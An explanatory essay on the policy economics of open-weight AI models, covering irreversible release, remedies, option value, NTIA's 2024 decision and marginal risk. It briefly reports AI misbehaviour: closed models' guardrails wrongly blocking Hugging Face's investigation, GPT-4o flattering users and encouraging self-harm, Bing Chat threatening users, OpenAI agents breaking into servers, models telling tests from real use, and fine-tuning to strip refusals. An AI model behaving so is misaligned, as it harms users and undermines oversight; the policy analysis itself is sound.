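# Open-weight AI models that cannot be recalled, and the limits of regulating them after the fact

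## What publishing model weights gives up, and what regulating after the fact relies on

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, billions of them in a large language model, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the training data or the developer's permission. People can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as an app, a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can change or end that access at any time.

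The difference matters for regulation because a common approach to new technology is to wait for evidence of harm before restricting it. That approach works only if acting late still does some good, as it usually does with a closed model. But a developer can't take back copies of weights it has published, so it is much less clear what a later decision can achieve.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

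The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, training data and code and no limits on use. Most AI called "open source" falls short of the most open level because the developer publishes the weights but keeps the data and the training code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can run and alter such a model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Many releases also carry a licence that forbids certain uses, but these licences are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly ruled out.

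Hardware limits who can run which open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device. He adds that most of the capable open-weight models now come from Chinese developers, and gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. It can adapt a general model to legal drafting, medical note-taking or a language the original developer neglected. It can also add abilities the developer left out, or make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

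That habit is a safeguard built into the weights themselves. The developer applies others on its own servers, including filters that screen requests and answers, staff and software that watch for misuse, and rules about who may hold an account. A person running a private copy does so without these safeguards. The trained refusals come with the copy, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable them.

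### What openness provides

Both sides agree on a good deal. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a July 2026 company statement. He granted that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

The most obvious benefit of publishing weights is privacy. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines, so patient records and account details don't have to leave the building. Open models can also be cheaper, though the saving varies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of running pairs of models with similar hacking skills on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, against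 $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, against $6.12 for the open GLM-5.2. These figures rest on advertised prices, and the open models were newer, so openness doesn't explain the whole difference. Competition explains some of it. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, any company with servers can offer a published model to customers, and competition among those hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing.

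Publishing weights also helps researchers, because many studies of how models work inside require them. A published model also stays available after a closed one would have been withdrawn, so others can repeat an experiment. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but add that some research needs more than the weights. Tracing a model's bias to its source, for instance, requires the training data.

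Open weights also give users independence from a single supplier. AISI notes that the provider of an open model can't alter or retire the copy a customer already runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face tried to use advanced closed models in its investigation, but their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. Without them, its ability to study its own break-in would have depended on another firm's filters.

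### Which remedies survive publication

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced AI, lists what a developer can do once a released model proves dangerous: restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, limit what it can do, ban certain applications, or shut it down. A developer can combine these options, for example by cutting off everyone except a list of hospitals and emergency services. All of them work only if the developer still controls the model, and the framework describes them as largely unenforceable for models such as Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published.

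The table takes the main remedies one at a time, with prosecution added, since that one belongs to the state.

| Remedy | With a closed model | Does it survive publication? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | The developer switches off the service | Only in part | Hosts can delete their copies and stop new downloads from their sites, but private copies keep working |
| Patch it | Every user gets the corrected version | Only for willing users | The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone adopt it |
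| Filter requests or cap the number per hour | The developer's servers apply the limit | No, on private machines | Whoever runs the model can switch the filter off or ignore the cap |
| Monitor use | The developer can search its logs for signs of misuse | Only on hosted services | The developer sees nothing of what happens on other people's computers |
| Ban accounts | The user loses access | Only on hosted services | A banned user can try another host or run a private copy |
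| Limit who gets access | The developer checks customers and keeps a list | No, once the files are in circulation | People can pass copies on, though the cost of hardware still keeps some out |
| Prosecute users | The state can punish a crime, often with the developer's logs as evidence | Yes, with more difficulty | The law still applies to the user, but private use may leave no logs, and Bengio and colleagues find it unclear who should answer for a modified model |

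In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model it could not roll back in the same way. Casper and colleagues, who draw this contrast, put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month.

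AISI says that on release the developer's options "are lost permanently". This is true of the developer, but slightly too strong as a general claim, because other kinds of control remain. After release, nobody can be sure again that a given person lacks the model, or reliably know what a private copy has become after more training. But some copies run where others can control them. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between open models run on the user's own hardware, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, and on a dedicated hosting service. A hosting service knows which models its customers use, so it can monitor them or cut them off, perhaps in coordination with the developer. This might cover most users of a very large model that few people can run at home, but if a model runs on a laptop, it covers only those who choose to use a host.

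Although releasing a model's weights is irreversible, Bengio and colleagues judge that removing the model from well-known sites is still a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. They consider it a weak barrier to motivated people, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

A released model also becomes less dangerous with age, though more so for some kinds of misuse than others. A two-year-old model will attract fewer users when better ones are free, and software makers may by then have fixed the flaws it could exploit, but a workable recipe for a poison doesn't go out of date in the same way.

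Closed models carry permanent risks of their own. A service can't recall an answer it has already given. Competitors can also train their own models on a closed model's answers (distillation), and they keep whatever ability they capture even after the original goes offline. Theft is the gravest risk, because stolen weights are as hard to recover as published ones and the thief has none of the developer's commercial or legal reasons for caution. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, and expect some of the necessary security work to take years. Keeping a model closed therefore preserves the power to withdraw it only while the developer's security holds. This still differs greatly from publication, which gives up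 that power immediately and deliberately.

### What a wait-and-see policy needs

A wait-and-see policy holds back restrictions until evidence of harm or danger appears, and then acts on it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is perhaps the closest thing to a manifesto for this policy. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed the open letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories don't use the phrase "wait and see", but they warn against "premature restrictions on open models" and support "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". They also concede that developers can't control weights once they are published. Their arguments are better than a mere plea to be left alone, but many signatories sell or depend on open models, which is a reason to check those arguments.

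The first argument is that forecasts of catastrophe from AI rest on chains of untested assumptions, and that putting a number on them makes them look firmer than they are. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes this argument, drawing on its two writers' long experience of environmental debates. In those debates, they write, new risks usually turned out to resemble old ones, and the useful remedies were less sweeping than the alarm implied. They claim no expertise in AI, and they accept that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with it. Kapoor and colleagues found that most past studies of the misuse of open models had not clearly measured how much these models add to what people could already do.

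A rule based on guesses can also do harm immediately. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater danger at present is the loss of innovation and liberty if government favours one kind of model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that domestic rules penalising open models would cede leadership in them to other countries. Bengio and colleagues, who take no side on policy, note that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

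Özcan and her co-authors, arguing for caution, reply that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that by the time clear evidence of harm arrives, it may be too late to intervene. The optimists' best point is that strict rules should not be based on test results, because tests before release are immature and some models can tell a test from real use. That is fair, but it also weakens their case, because the same flaws mean that more of the dangers will come to light only after release, when a published model can no longer be recalled.

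For waiting to work as a policy, four things have to happen:

1. Evidence of danger appears.
2. Someone who can interpret it sees it.
3. Someone has the power to act on it.
4. The act works, in the sense that it prevents a good part of the harm still to come.

An invented case in *Deployment Corrections* shows all four with a closed model. A company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. This turns out to make autonomous agents practical, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team sees the story, has a plan ready, and restores the old limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers. Over the following months, the company identifies the people responsible, tightens its controls, and then raises the limit again.

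When a model's weights are open, evidence of what it can do may appear sooner, since any laboratory in the world can examine it. It is harder to see how people use the model. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons; it had banned and reported the accounts. CBS News attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic running Claude on its own closed system. Nobody can monitor private copies of an open model in the same way.

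The power to act is limited for both open and closed models. A government may have no authority over a foreign developer, and the developer of a closed model may hesitate to shut it down because customers have built products on it and rivals would gain. The quick withdrawals on record are of new systems that few people relied on. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days.

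The last step is the one in question for open-weight models. In the invented case, the company had a limit it could restore. If it had published the weights, the journalists could still have run the story and the security team could still have met, but the company could not have changed the setting on anyone else's machine. Even if a regulator orders a withdrawal and the developer and every large host comply, a group that downloaded the model a month earlier still has it. How much harm the group can do then depends on the hardware it can get and on whatever else the harm requires, such as DNA that a supplier might refuse to make.

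## When waiting for evidence pays if the act cannot be undone

Economists worked out a theory of irreversible choices long before anyone published a language model, beginning with choices about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when a society should develop wild land if it can't restore the land afterwards but will understand better in a few years what it was worth.

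### The value of keeping an option open

Suppose a dam would be worth 100. The untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances, and the answer will arrive in a few years. On average the valley is worth 90, so a planner who works with averages builds the dam now. A planner who waits will build only if the valley proves to be worth 40, and will keep it if it proves to be worth 140. That plan is worth 120 on average, or 20 more than building at once. The extra 20 is the option value, the worth of being able to decide later with better information. (The figures are invented, and they leave out what the delay itself costs.)

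Fisher (1997) restates the general result in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A planner who keeps the choice open can take the better outcome in each case, for an average benefit of E[max(develop, preserve)]. Deciding today on averages yields only the better of the two averages, max(E[develop], E[preserve]). The difference is the option value, which is never negative. Fisher counts benefits in money, so the result holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

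Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, similarly concluded that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often. The paper's example is a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

Delaying an act that can't be undone is justified only if people learn something from the delay and the option value exceeds what is lost by waiting. The OECD names three conditions: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Without an opportunity to learn more, as Fisher notes, postponing the decision gains nothing.

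### Waiting to regulate and waiting to publish

"Waiting" can mean two opposite things in the debate over open models. It can mean that a regulator delays a rule while developers go on publishing, or that a developer delays releasing the weights.

Option value is a reason to delay an irreversible step, which here is publishing the model's weights. It therefore supports a developer who keeps a model closed while studying it. A regulator who allows publication while gathering evidence can't rely on the same argument, because the weights can't be recalled once the evidence arrives. Waiting is much less risky for the regulator when the model is closed, since the developer can still withdraw it.

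The vocabulary of environmental policy makes the case for waiting harder to see. Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) contrasts "act, then learn" with "wait and learn". In climate policy, acting means cutting emissions, so the cautious course is to act. With model weights, the cautious course is to delay publishing them, which looks like doing nothing.

The founder of Drupal, free software for building websites, supports open weights but writes in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting a release. If a model made catastrophe much easier, he says, its release could be the last moment anyone had meaningful control. He would still allow publication by default.

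### When the prospect of learning justifies caution

Expecting to learn more doesn't always justify caution now. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) modelled a society that consumes a substance that may prove toxic. The damage depends on how much people consume over two periods, and research between the periods gives a better estimate of how toxic the substance is.

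Better research has two opposing effects on how much people should consume in the first period. They can expect to make a better decision later, which leaves them better off and less worried, so they consume more now. But they will also consume a lot later if the news is good and little if it is bad. This makes their future consumption more variable, which is a reason to consume less now.

The balance depends on people's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike a gamble, and their prudence, which is how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. In the cases the three economists could solve, better research justifies lower consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. For a utility function v, which turns consumption into well-being, prudence is P = −v‴/v″, risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, and the condition is P > 2A. For one standard family of utility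 functions, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Published estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may well fail.

Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues ran a simulation in which the two effects of better research cancelled exactly. When they added a rule that society couldn't remove the toxic stock faster than it decayed, people consumed less in the first period if the research was informative enough. With higher risk aversion, though, the effects opposed each other, and more information sometimes led to more consumption. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails under some conditions.

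These complications arise mainly because people can consume a little more or a little less. A developer either publishes a given model or doesn't, which is more like deciding whether to build the dam, so Arrow and Fisher's simpler result is the better guide to a single release. The result of Gollier and his co-authors is more relevant to how quickly a whole industry should open up its models.

### A worked example

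The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model and is looking two periods ahead, say two half-years. The model brings society benefits of B = 10 per period if it is open and b = 7 if it is closed. There is a probability p = 0.05 that it is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed. If it is dangerous and open, society is H = 400 worse off in period two than if the model were closed.

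The developer can publish now. Or it can open a closed window: offer the model only as a service in period one, then publish unless the danger has come to light. Three more quantities matter:

- The detection chance, r, is the chance that the closed window reveals the danger, if there is one.
- The marginal share, m, is the share of the harm that depends on this release. If criminals could do 90% of the damage with other tools, m is 0.1.
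- The surviving share, s, is the share of the harm that survives every later measure, such as a DNA supplier refusing an order or a software company fixing a flaw.

Waiting costs B − b = 3 in period one, whatever happens. It makes a difference in period two only if the model is dangerous and the window reveals it. Otherwise the developer publishes anyway, and period two is the same as if it had published at the start. The chance that waiting makes a difference is therefore r × p, and the harm it then prevents is H × m × s. Publishing now beats a closed first period only if

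r × p × H × m × s < B − b

With r = 0.5, the first three terms come to 0.5 × 0.05 × 400 = 10, so the condition becomes 10 × m × s < 3.

| Marginal share (m) | Surviving share (s) | Average harm prevented by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | Publish now |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Publish now |

Publishing can be the better choice even when neither m nor s is tiny. In the middle row, this release accounts for half the harm, and later measures stop only half of what remains.

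The example assumes that there are no false alarms, so the window never leads a developer to hold back a safe model. It also assumes no harm in period one, which makes publishing now look better, and no misuse or theft of the closed model, which makes waiting look better. Finally, it assumes that the developer acts on whatever it finds, that benefits and harms can be measured on one scale with no extra weight for catastrophe, and that m and s reduce the net harm proportionally.

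In the first row, one closed period isn't enough. If no danger is found in that period, the chance of danger falls only from 5% to about 2.6%. Publishing in period two would then cause an average harm of about 10 for a gain of 3, so the developer should keep the model closed for longer. If r were 0.9, a clean result would lower the chance to about 0.5%, and publishing would be worth the risk.

If r is zero, a developer who waits gives up 3, learns nothing and publishes the same model later. Someone might still argue for never publishing it, but only from what people already know about the danger.

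A closed window therefore needs enough time and testing to raise r, and Kimi K3's lasted only eleven days. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. With AI models, publication produces some of the evidence, because outside laboratories can then retrain the model and examine its workings. If a developer can't give testers similar access during the closed window, r will be lower and people will learn more from publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model.

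### What the optimists are claiming

Much of the optimistic case consists of claims about m and s. People who say that a criminal could use a search engine, a textbook or an older model instead are claiming that m is small. Estimates of m, or the lack of them, were also a reason for the 2024 US decision to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

People who point to other safeguards are claiming that s is small. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) lists banks that can block payments, social media companies that can remove content, security firms that can fix flaws, and suppliers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA that can refuse a sale. The commentary concedes that a developer may be unable to withdraw an open model if someone finds a dangerous ability after release, but argues, in terms of the example, that m × s is low enough to publish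 anyway.

That reply is coherent, but whether it is correct depends on the model and the harm. A bank's fraud controls lower s for scams but not for pathogens. The figures also change over time. According to the commentary, even the best models in August 2025 gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That claim about m needs to be checked again with each stronger release. The Drupal founder wrote in July 2026 that he had seen no public evidence of an open model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but he thought one would eventually appear.

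It is also easy to count the same reassurance twice. If DNA suppliers would refuse an order whichever model the customer had used, that lowers s. Someone who also lowers m, citing the same refusal as proof that the model adds little, understates the danger.

### The lasting costs of restriction

Restricting a model can also have permanent effects. Sunstein observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people don't get the oil when they would otherwise have had it. The loss of 3 from a closed window is of this kind.

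He finds two more useful meanings of irreversible harm. One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures. The other is the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. Deaths in an epidemic would also be irreplaceable losses, and a single number such as H captures them poorly.

The example leaves out harms that continue after the period when models are kept closed. AI Frontiers warns of a "digital feudalism" in which everyone depends on a few large companies for capable AI and nobody outside them can inspect or adapt it. Once businesses have built their systems around those companies, allowing open models later might not restore the lost competition. A restriction can also outlast its purpose, since the companies it shields from competition have a reason to defend it. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence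 and that governments can misuse precaution for protectionism.

Pollution controls raise the same problem. In work that Gollier and colleagues cite, the economist Charles Kolstad noted that a society can't immediately undo its investment in such controls if it then learns that the damage is low. When he included this in his model, early precaution was no longer the best policy.

The calculation should include C, the expected lasting loss from a restriction. Publishing now is then better when r × p × H × m × s is smaller than B − b + C. In the first row of the table, C would have to be more than 7 to change the answer. C could be that large, especially if one rule covered many models and kept safe ones closed for years. This is much less likely with a delay that applies to one release and ends on a fixed date.

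Publishing a model is still more permanent than passing a bad rule, because a legislature can repeal the rule, however slowly, and developers can then publish the models they had held back, but nobody can gather up every copy of a published model. This is a reason to prefer short delays with a fixed end to open-ended bans, but a much weaker reason to have no delay at all.

### If other countries publish anyway

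A restriction in one country may also have no effect. The Drupal founder would block a release only if it were clear that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The restriction would fail his second condition if users could download a similar model from another country.

In the example this is another claim about m, because little of the harm depends on the release at home if a foreign developer is about to publish an equally dangerous model. If the rival publishes a week later, m is very small, but if it publishes near the end of period two, most of the harm still depends on the first release. The longer delay could also give defenders time to prepare, which would lower s.

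Suppose five developers in five countries each have a similar model. Each can truthfully say that holding back alone would achieve little, because the other four will publish. If they all act on this argument, all five publish, and the harm follows even though each developer's m was close to zero. Gollier and Treich (2003) give a related reason why precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or where pollution is global.

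A low m can be a good reason for one country not to act alone, but also a reason for countries to act together. The value of m depends partly on whose open model is strongest, and the developer of that model has the weakest case for claiming a low m. Chinese companies now publish most of the capable open models, so a US restriction on a weaker American model might accomplish very little.

### How much evidence policy should demand

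Many people who work on AI policy think governments should have strong evidence before they impose strict rules. Seventeen researchers wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that year, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

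AI Frontiers applies this view to open frontier models. It would permit them by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures couldn't reduce. It says regulators should consider how confident they are in a risk estimate, as well as how likely and severe the harm is. It argues that people wouldn't accept limits on speech, groceries or the web without compelling evidence, and that AI should be no different.

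*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several of these calls for evidence and argues that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a record of success can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

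They also compare today's arguments with those of earlier industries. They print part of a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing the California bill beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing climate action, and challenge readers to tell them apart. The passages are hard to distinguish, but similar wording doesn't make the claim about AI false. Their complaint about conflicts of interest is more specific, since five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the original article didn't disclose. Closed developers also have a stake, because limits on open models would remove some of their competition.

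Another objection concerns p. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. If the same is true of a dangerous open model, the worked example has no single answer, but it still has a threshold. With r at 0.5 and both m and s at 1, waiting is the better choice if p is above 1.5%, so a developer only has to judge whether p is above or below that. But H is a guess too, and doubling it halves the threshold. People can use the example to find the assumption they disagree about, but not to settle the disagreement.

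The demand for strong evidence before a "highly committal" step also applies to publishing. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, and developers often decide to release them based on a few weeks of tests. Defenders of openness can answer that in a free society the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to forbid something. That principle is reasonable for most products, but it works best when a government can still correct its mistake after the proof arrives.

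In practice the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as registering a model or paying for an independent risk assessment. They accept that limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, but they want the procedural rules now because these would produce the missing evidence at a lower cost. AI Frontiers is hostile to precaution, but it would accept independent tests before release, shared results and a written explanation of the decision to publish.

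A compulsory closed window falls between the two kinds of rule. It temporarily stops a developer from publishing a model's weights in order to produce evidence. Critics could fairly object to a window without a testing plan, since r would then be close to zero.

Timing also matters more for open models than for closed ones. Casper and colleagues propose fifteen measures for gathering evidence, including reports on how people use a model after release and documents describing how the developer could shut it down. These two can produce useful information about a closed model for as long as the service runs, but neither covers private copies of an open one. Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would still help, but a risk assessment can affect the decision to publish only if it is finished before the weights go online.

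## The 2024 US decision to monitor open models rather than restrict them

In 2024 a US government agency had to advise the president on whether to restrict companies from publishing the weights of their most capable models. It recommended allowing publication for the time being, gathering evidence, and keeping the option of restricting later models. The agency knew that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and it tried to plan around this problem.

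### Three options

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, did the work. It asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. That July it published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

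The order defined a dual-use model as one that does ordinary work but could also seriously threaten security, public health or the economy, for instance by helping non-experts make a biological weapon. The definition covered only models with tens of billions of parameters (roughly the same thing as weights). NTIA thought size was a poor guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the older Llama 2 70B on several tests.

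In a chapter called *Policy Approaches*, NTIA weighed several options, including restricting publication. The government could ban the publication of some models, control exports, license the firms that receive weights, or require developers to widen access in stages. Such restrictions might keep dangerous tools from terrorists and rival states. They would also slow research, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights as speech.

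At the other extreme, the government could leave developers alone or promote open models through subsidies and its own purchasing. That would burden companies least, but officials would learn less about the risks and have fewer ways to reduce them.

NTIA chose to monitor the models and build the government's ability to respond. It acknowledged that monitoring would cost public money, burden smaller companies and perhaps expose trade secrets, and that a badly run programme could cost a lot without reducing the risks much. But it judged the evidence too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. A ban would also have cut off the evidence that comes from studying published models.

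### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes a three-step plan that begins with the government collecting evidence. The government would encourage audits of AI models, and require them where it had the authority. It would also fund research and decide which models should be tested before anyone publishes their weights. For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a file listing warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.

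Next, they would compare the warning signs with the thresholds. If a risk crossed its threshold, and the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit, the government could forbid publication of the weights while allowing access through a hosted service, or order platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. It could also leave the model unrestricted and tighten other controls, such as those on the physical materials needed to make a weapon.

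The monitoring approach depends on evidence arriving in time. Most researchers study models that companies have already released, so they learn little about future models. NTIA warned that unless this changed, evidence for restricting weights "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning. It expected open models to match the abilities of the leading closed ones within months or years, so a dangerous ability would probably appear first in a model that its developer could still withdraw. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway". Officials would measure the lag, test the best closed models, and act before an open model caught up.

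Suppose government testers find that a new closed model can break into a company's network without human help, and that this crosses a threshold. Suppose also that open models are eight months behind. The government then has eight months to warn software companies, help them fix flaws, and decide whether to stop anyone from publishing the weights of an equally capable model. A rival's closed model has provided the closed window from the earlier worked example, without the open model's developer having to delay anything.

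This is better than waiting for an open model to cause harm, but it works only if the closed model comes first and is similar enough to the open one for its test results to apply. If an open model is the first to gain a dangerous skill, there is no advance warning. Even with plenty of warning, someone needs the legal power to act on it. NTIA suggested that export law or a new act of Congress might provide that power, but didn't examine the question in detail. It also conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

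### Marginal risk, the reasoning behind the decision

NTIA's case against immediate restrictions rested on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater when the weights are open than when a similar model is closed.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
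- It comes from future open models, over and above those already published.

The last condition follows because released models can't be recalled, so a new restriction can prevent only the risk that the next model would add. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one.

The case for restricting open models looked weak on the evidence available in 2024. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than a person could get from the internet. It considered the marginal risk from hacking unclear.

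Kapoor and colleagues had published a method for assessing marginal risk five months earlier. They adapted its six steps from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their examples is an attacker who uses an open model to search software for flaws automatically.

1. Identify the threat. The attacker might be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, each with different resources.
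2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and free hacking kits such as Metasploit. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies put several layers of protection around a system, run the same tools to find flaws first, and pay outsiders who report them.
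4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully automated the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed models were much safer here, since a company checking its own code and a thief checking someone else's may type the same request.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. Researchers had already used language models to extend the reach of a fuzzing tool, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
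6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will actually use them, and that stronger models won't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. But the method doesn't always clear open models. When they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they found that open models already added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

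The hacking result can also go out of date. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. A developer that does this no longer trusts the assumption, in the sixth step, that better models will leave the balance roughly where it was. Anyone relying on the 2024 conclusion today has to repeat the analysis with current models.

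Kapoor and colleagues then applied their steps to seven existing studies, one for each kind of misuse. Only the study of AI-generated child abuse images covered all six. Four had no adequate evidence at the fourth step, the one that matters most:

- A study of personalised scam emails didn't examine whether messages written with open models would get past the filters in email services.
- A study of disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of spreading it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably larger.
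- A study of pandemic pathogens didn't compare the model's help with what people could find online.
- A study of malicious software identified no particular attackers and made no comparison with closed models.

Because of these gaps, the studies alone don't show that open models increase the risk to society, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that the gaps don't prove the studies wrong. It would be just as mistaken to conclude from the gaps that the added risk is small, and NTIA did not do so. But developers go on publishing models while the evidence is missing, so the policy in effect accepts an unknown marginal risk. That may be sensible when the plausible harms are modest, but it is much harder to defend when they include a large epidemic.

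Kapoor and colleagues also say that their method isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and covers only the risks that somebody has thought of.

### When small increases add up

Each release in a long series can pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk climbs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, take this objection from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Several of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, so they are unlikely to be hostile to openness.

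Suppose that fifteen open models come out in succession, and that each adds 5% to the risk left by the last. A regulator compares each new model with those already available and will step in only if it adds 10% or more. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.)

| Release | Added to the risk left by the last release | Total risk, with the starting level as 1 |
|---|---|---|
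| 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5% | 1.28 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.48 |
| 9 | 5% | 1.55 |
| 15 | 5% | 2.08 |

After fifteen releases, the total risk is 1.05 to the power 15, or 2.08 times its starting level, and the regulator has never had a reason to act. The fifteenth release adds about twice as much risk as the first because it adds 5% of a larger amount.

NTIA's third condition allows this because each published model becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. That is the right comparison for a single decision, since blocking the fifteenth model would prevent only the fifteenth increase in risk. But a regulator who judges all fifteen models this way never considers how much total risk the country should accept. The five developers in the previous section, who each published because the others would, had the same problem all at once rather than over several years.

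Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that the risk can fall between releases as software companies fix flaws and banks improve their fraud checks, partly with the help of open models. If each release raises the risk by 5% and new defences then remove 5%, every round multiplies it by 1.05 × 0.95, or 0.9975. After fifteen rounds, the risk is about 4% lower than at the start. If defences remove only 2% each time, it is about 54% higher.

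Criminals may also replace an old model with a new one without becoming able to do more, in which case adding up fifteen separate increases overstates the total. The benefits of open models accumulate too, so it would be unfair to count only the harms.

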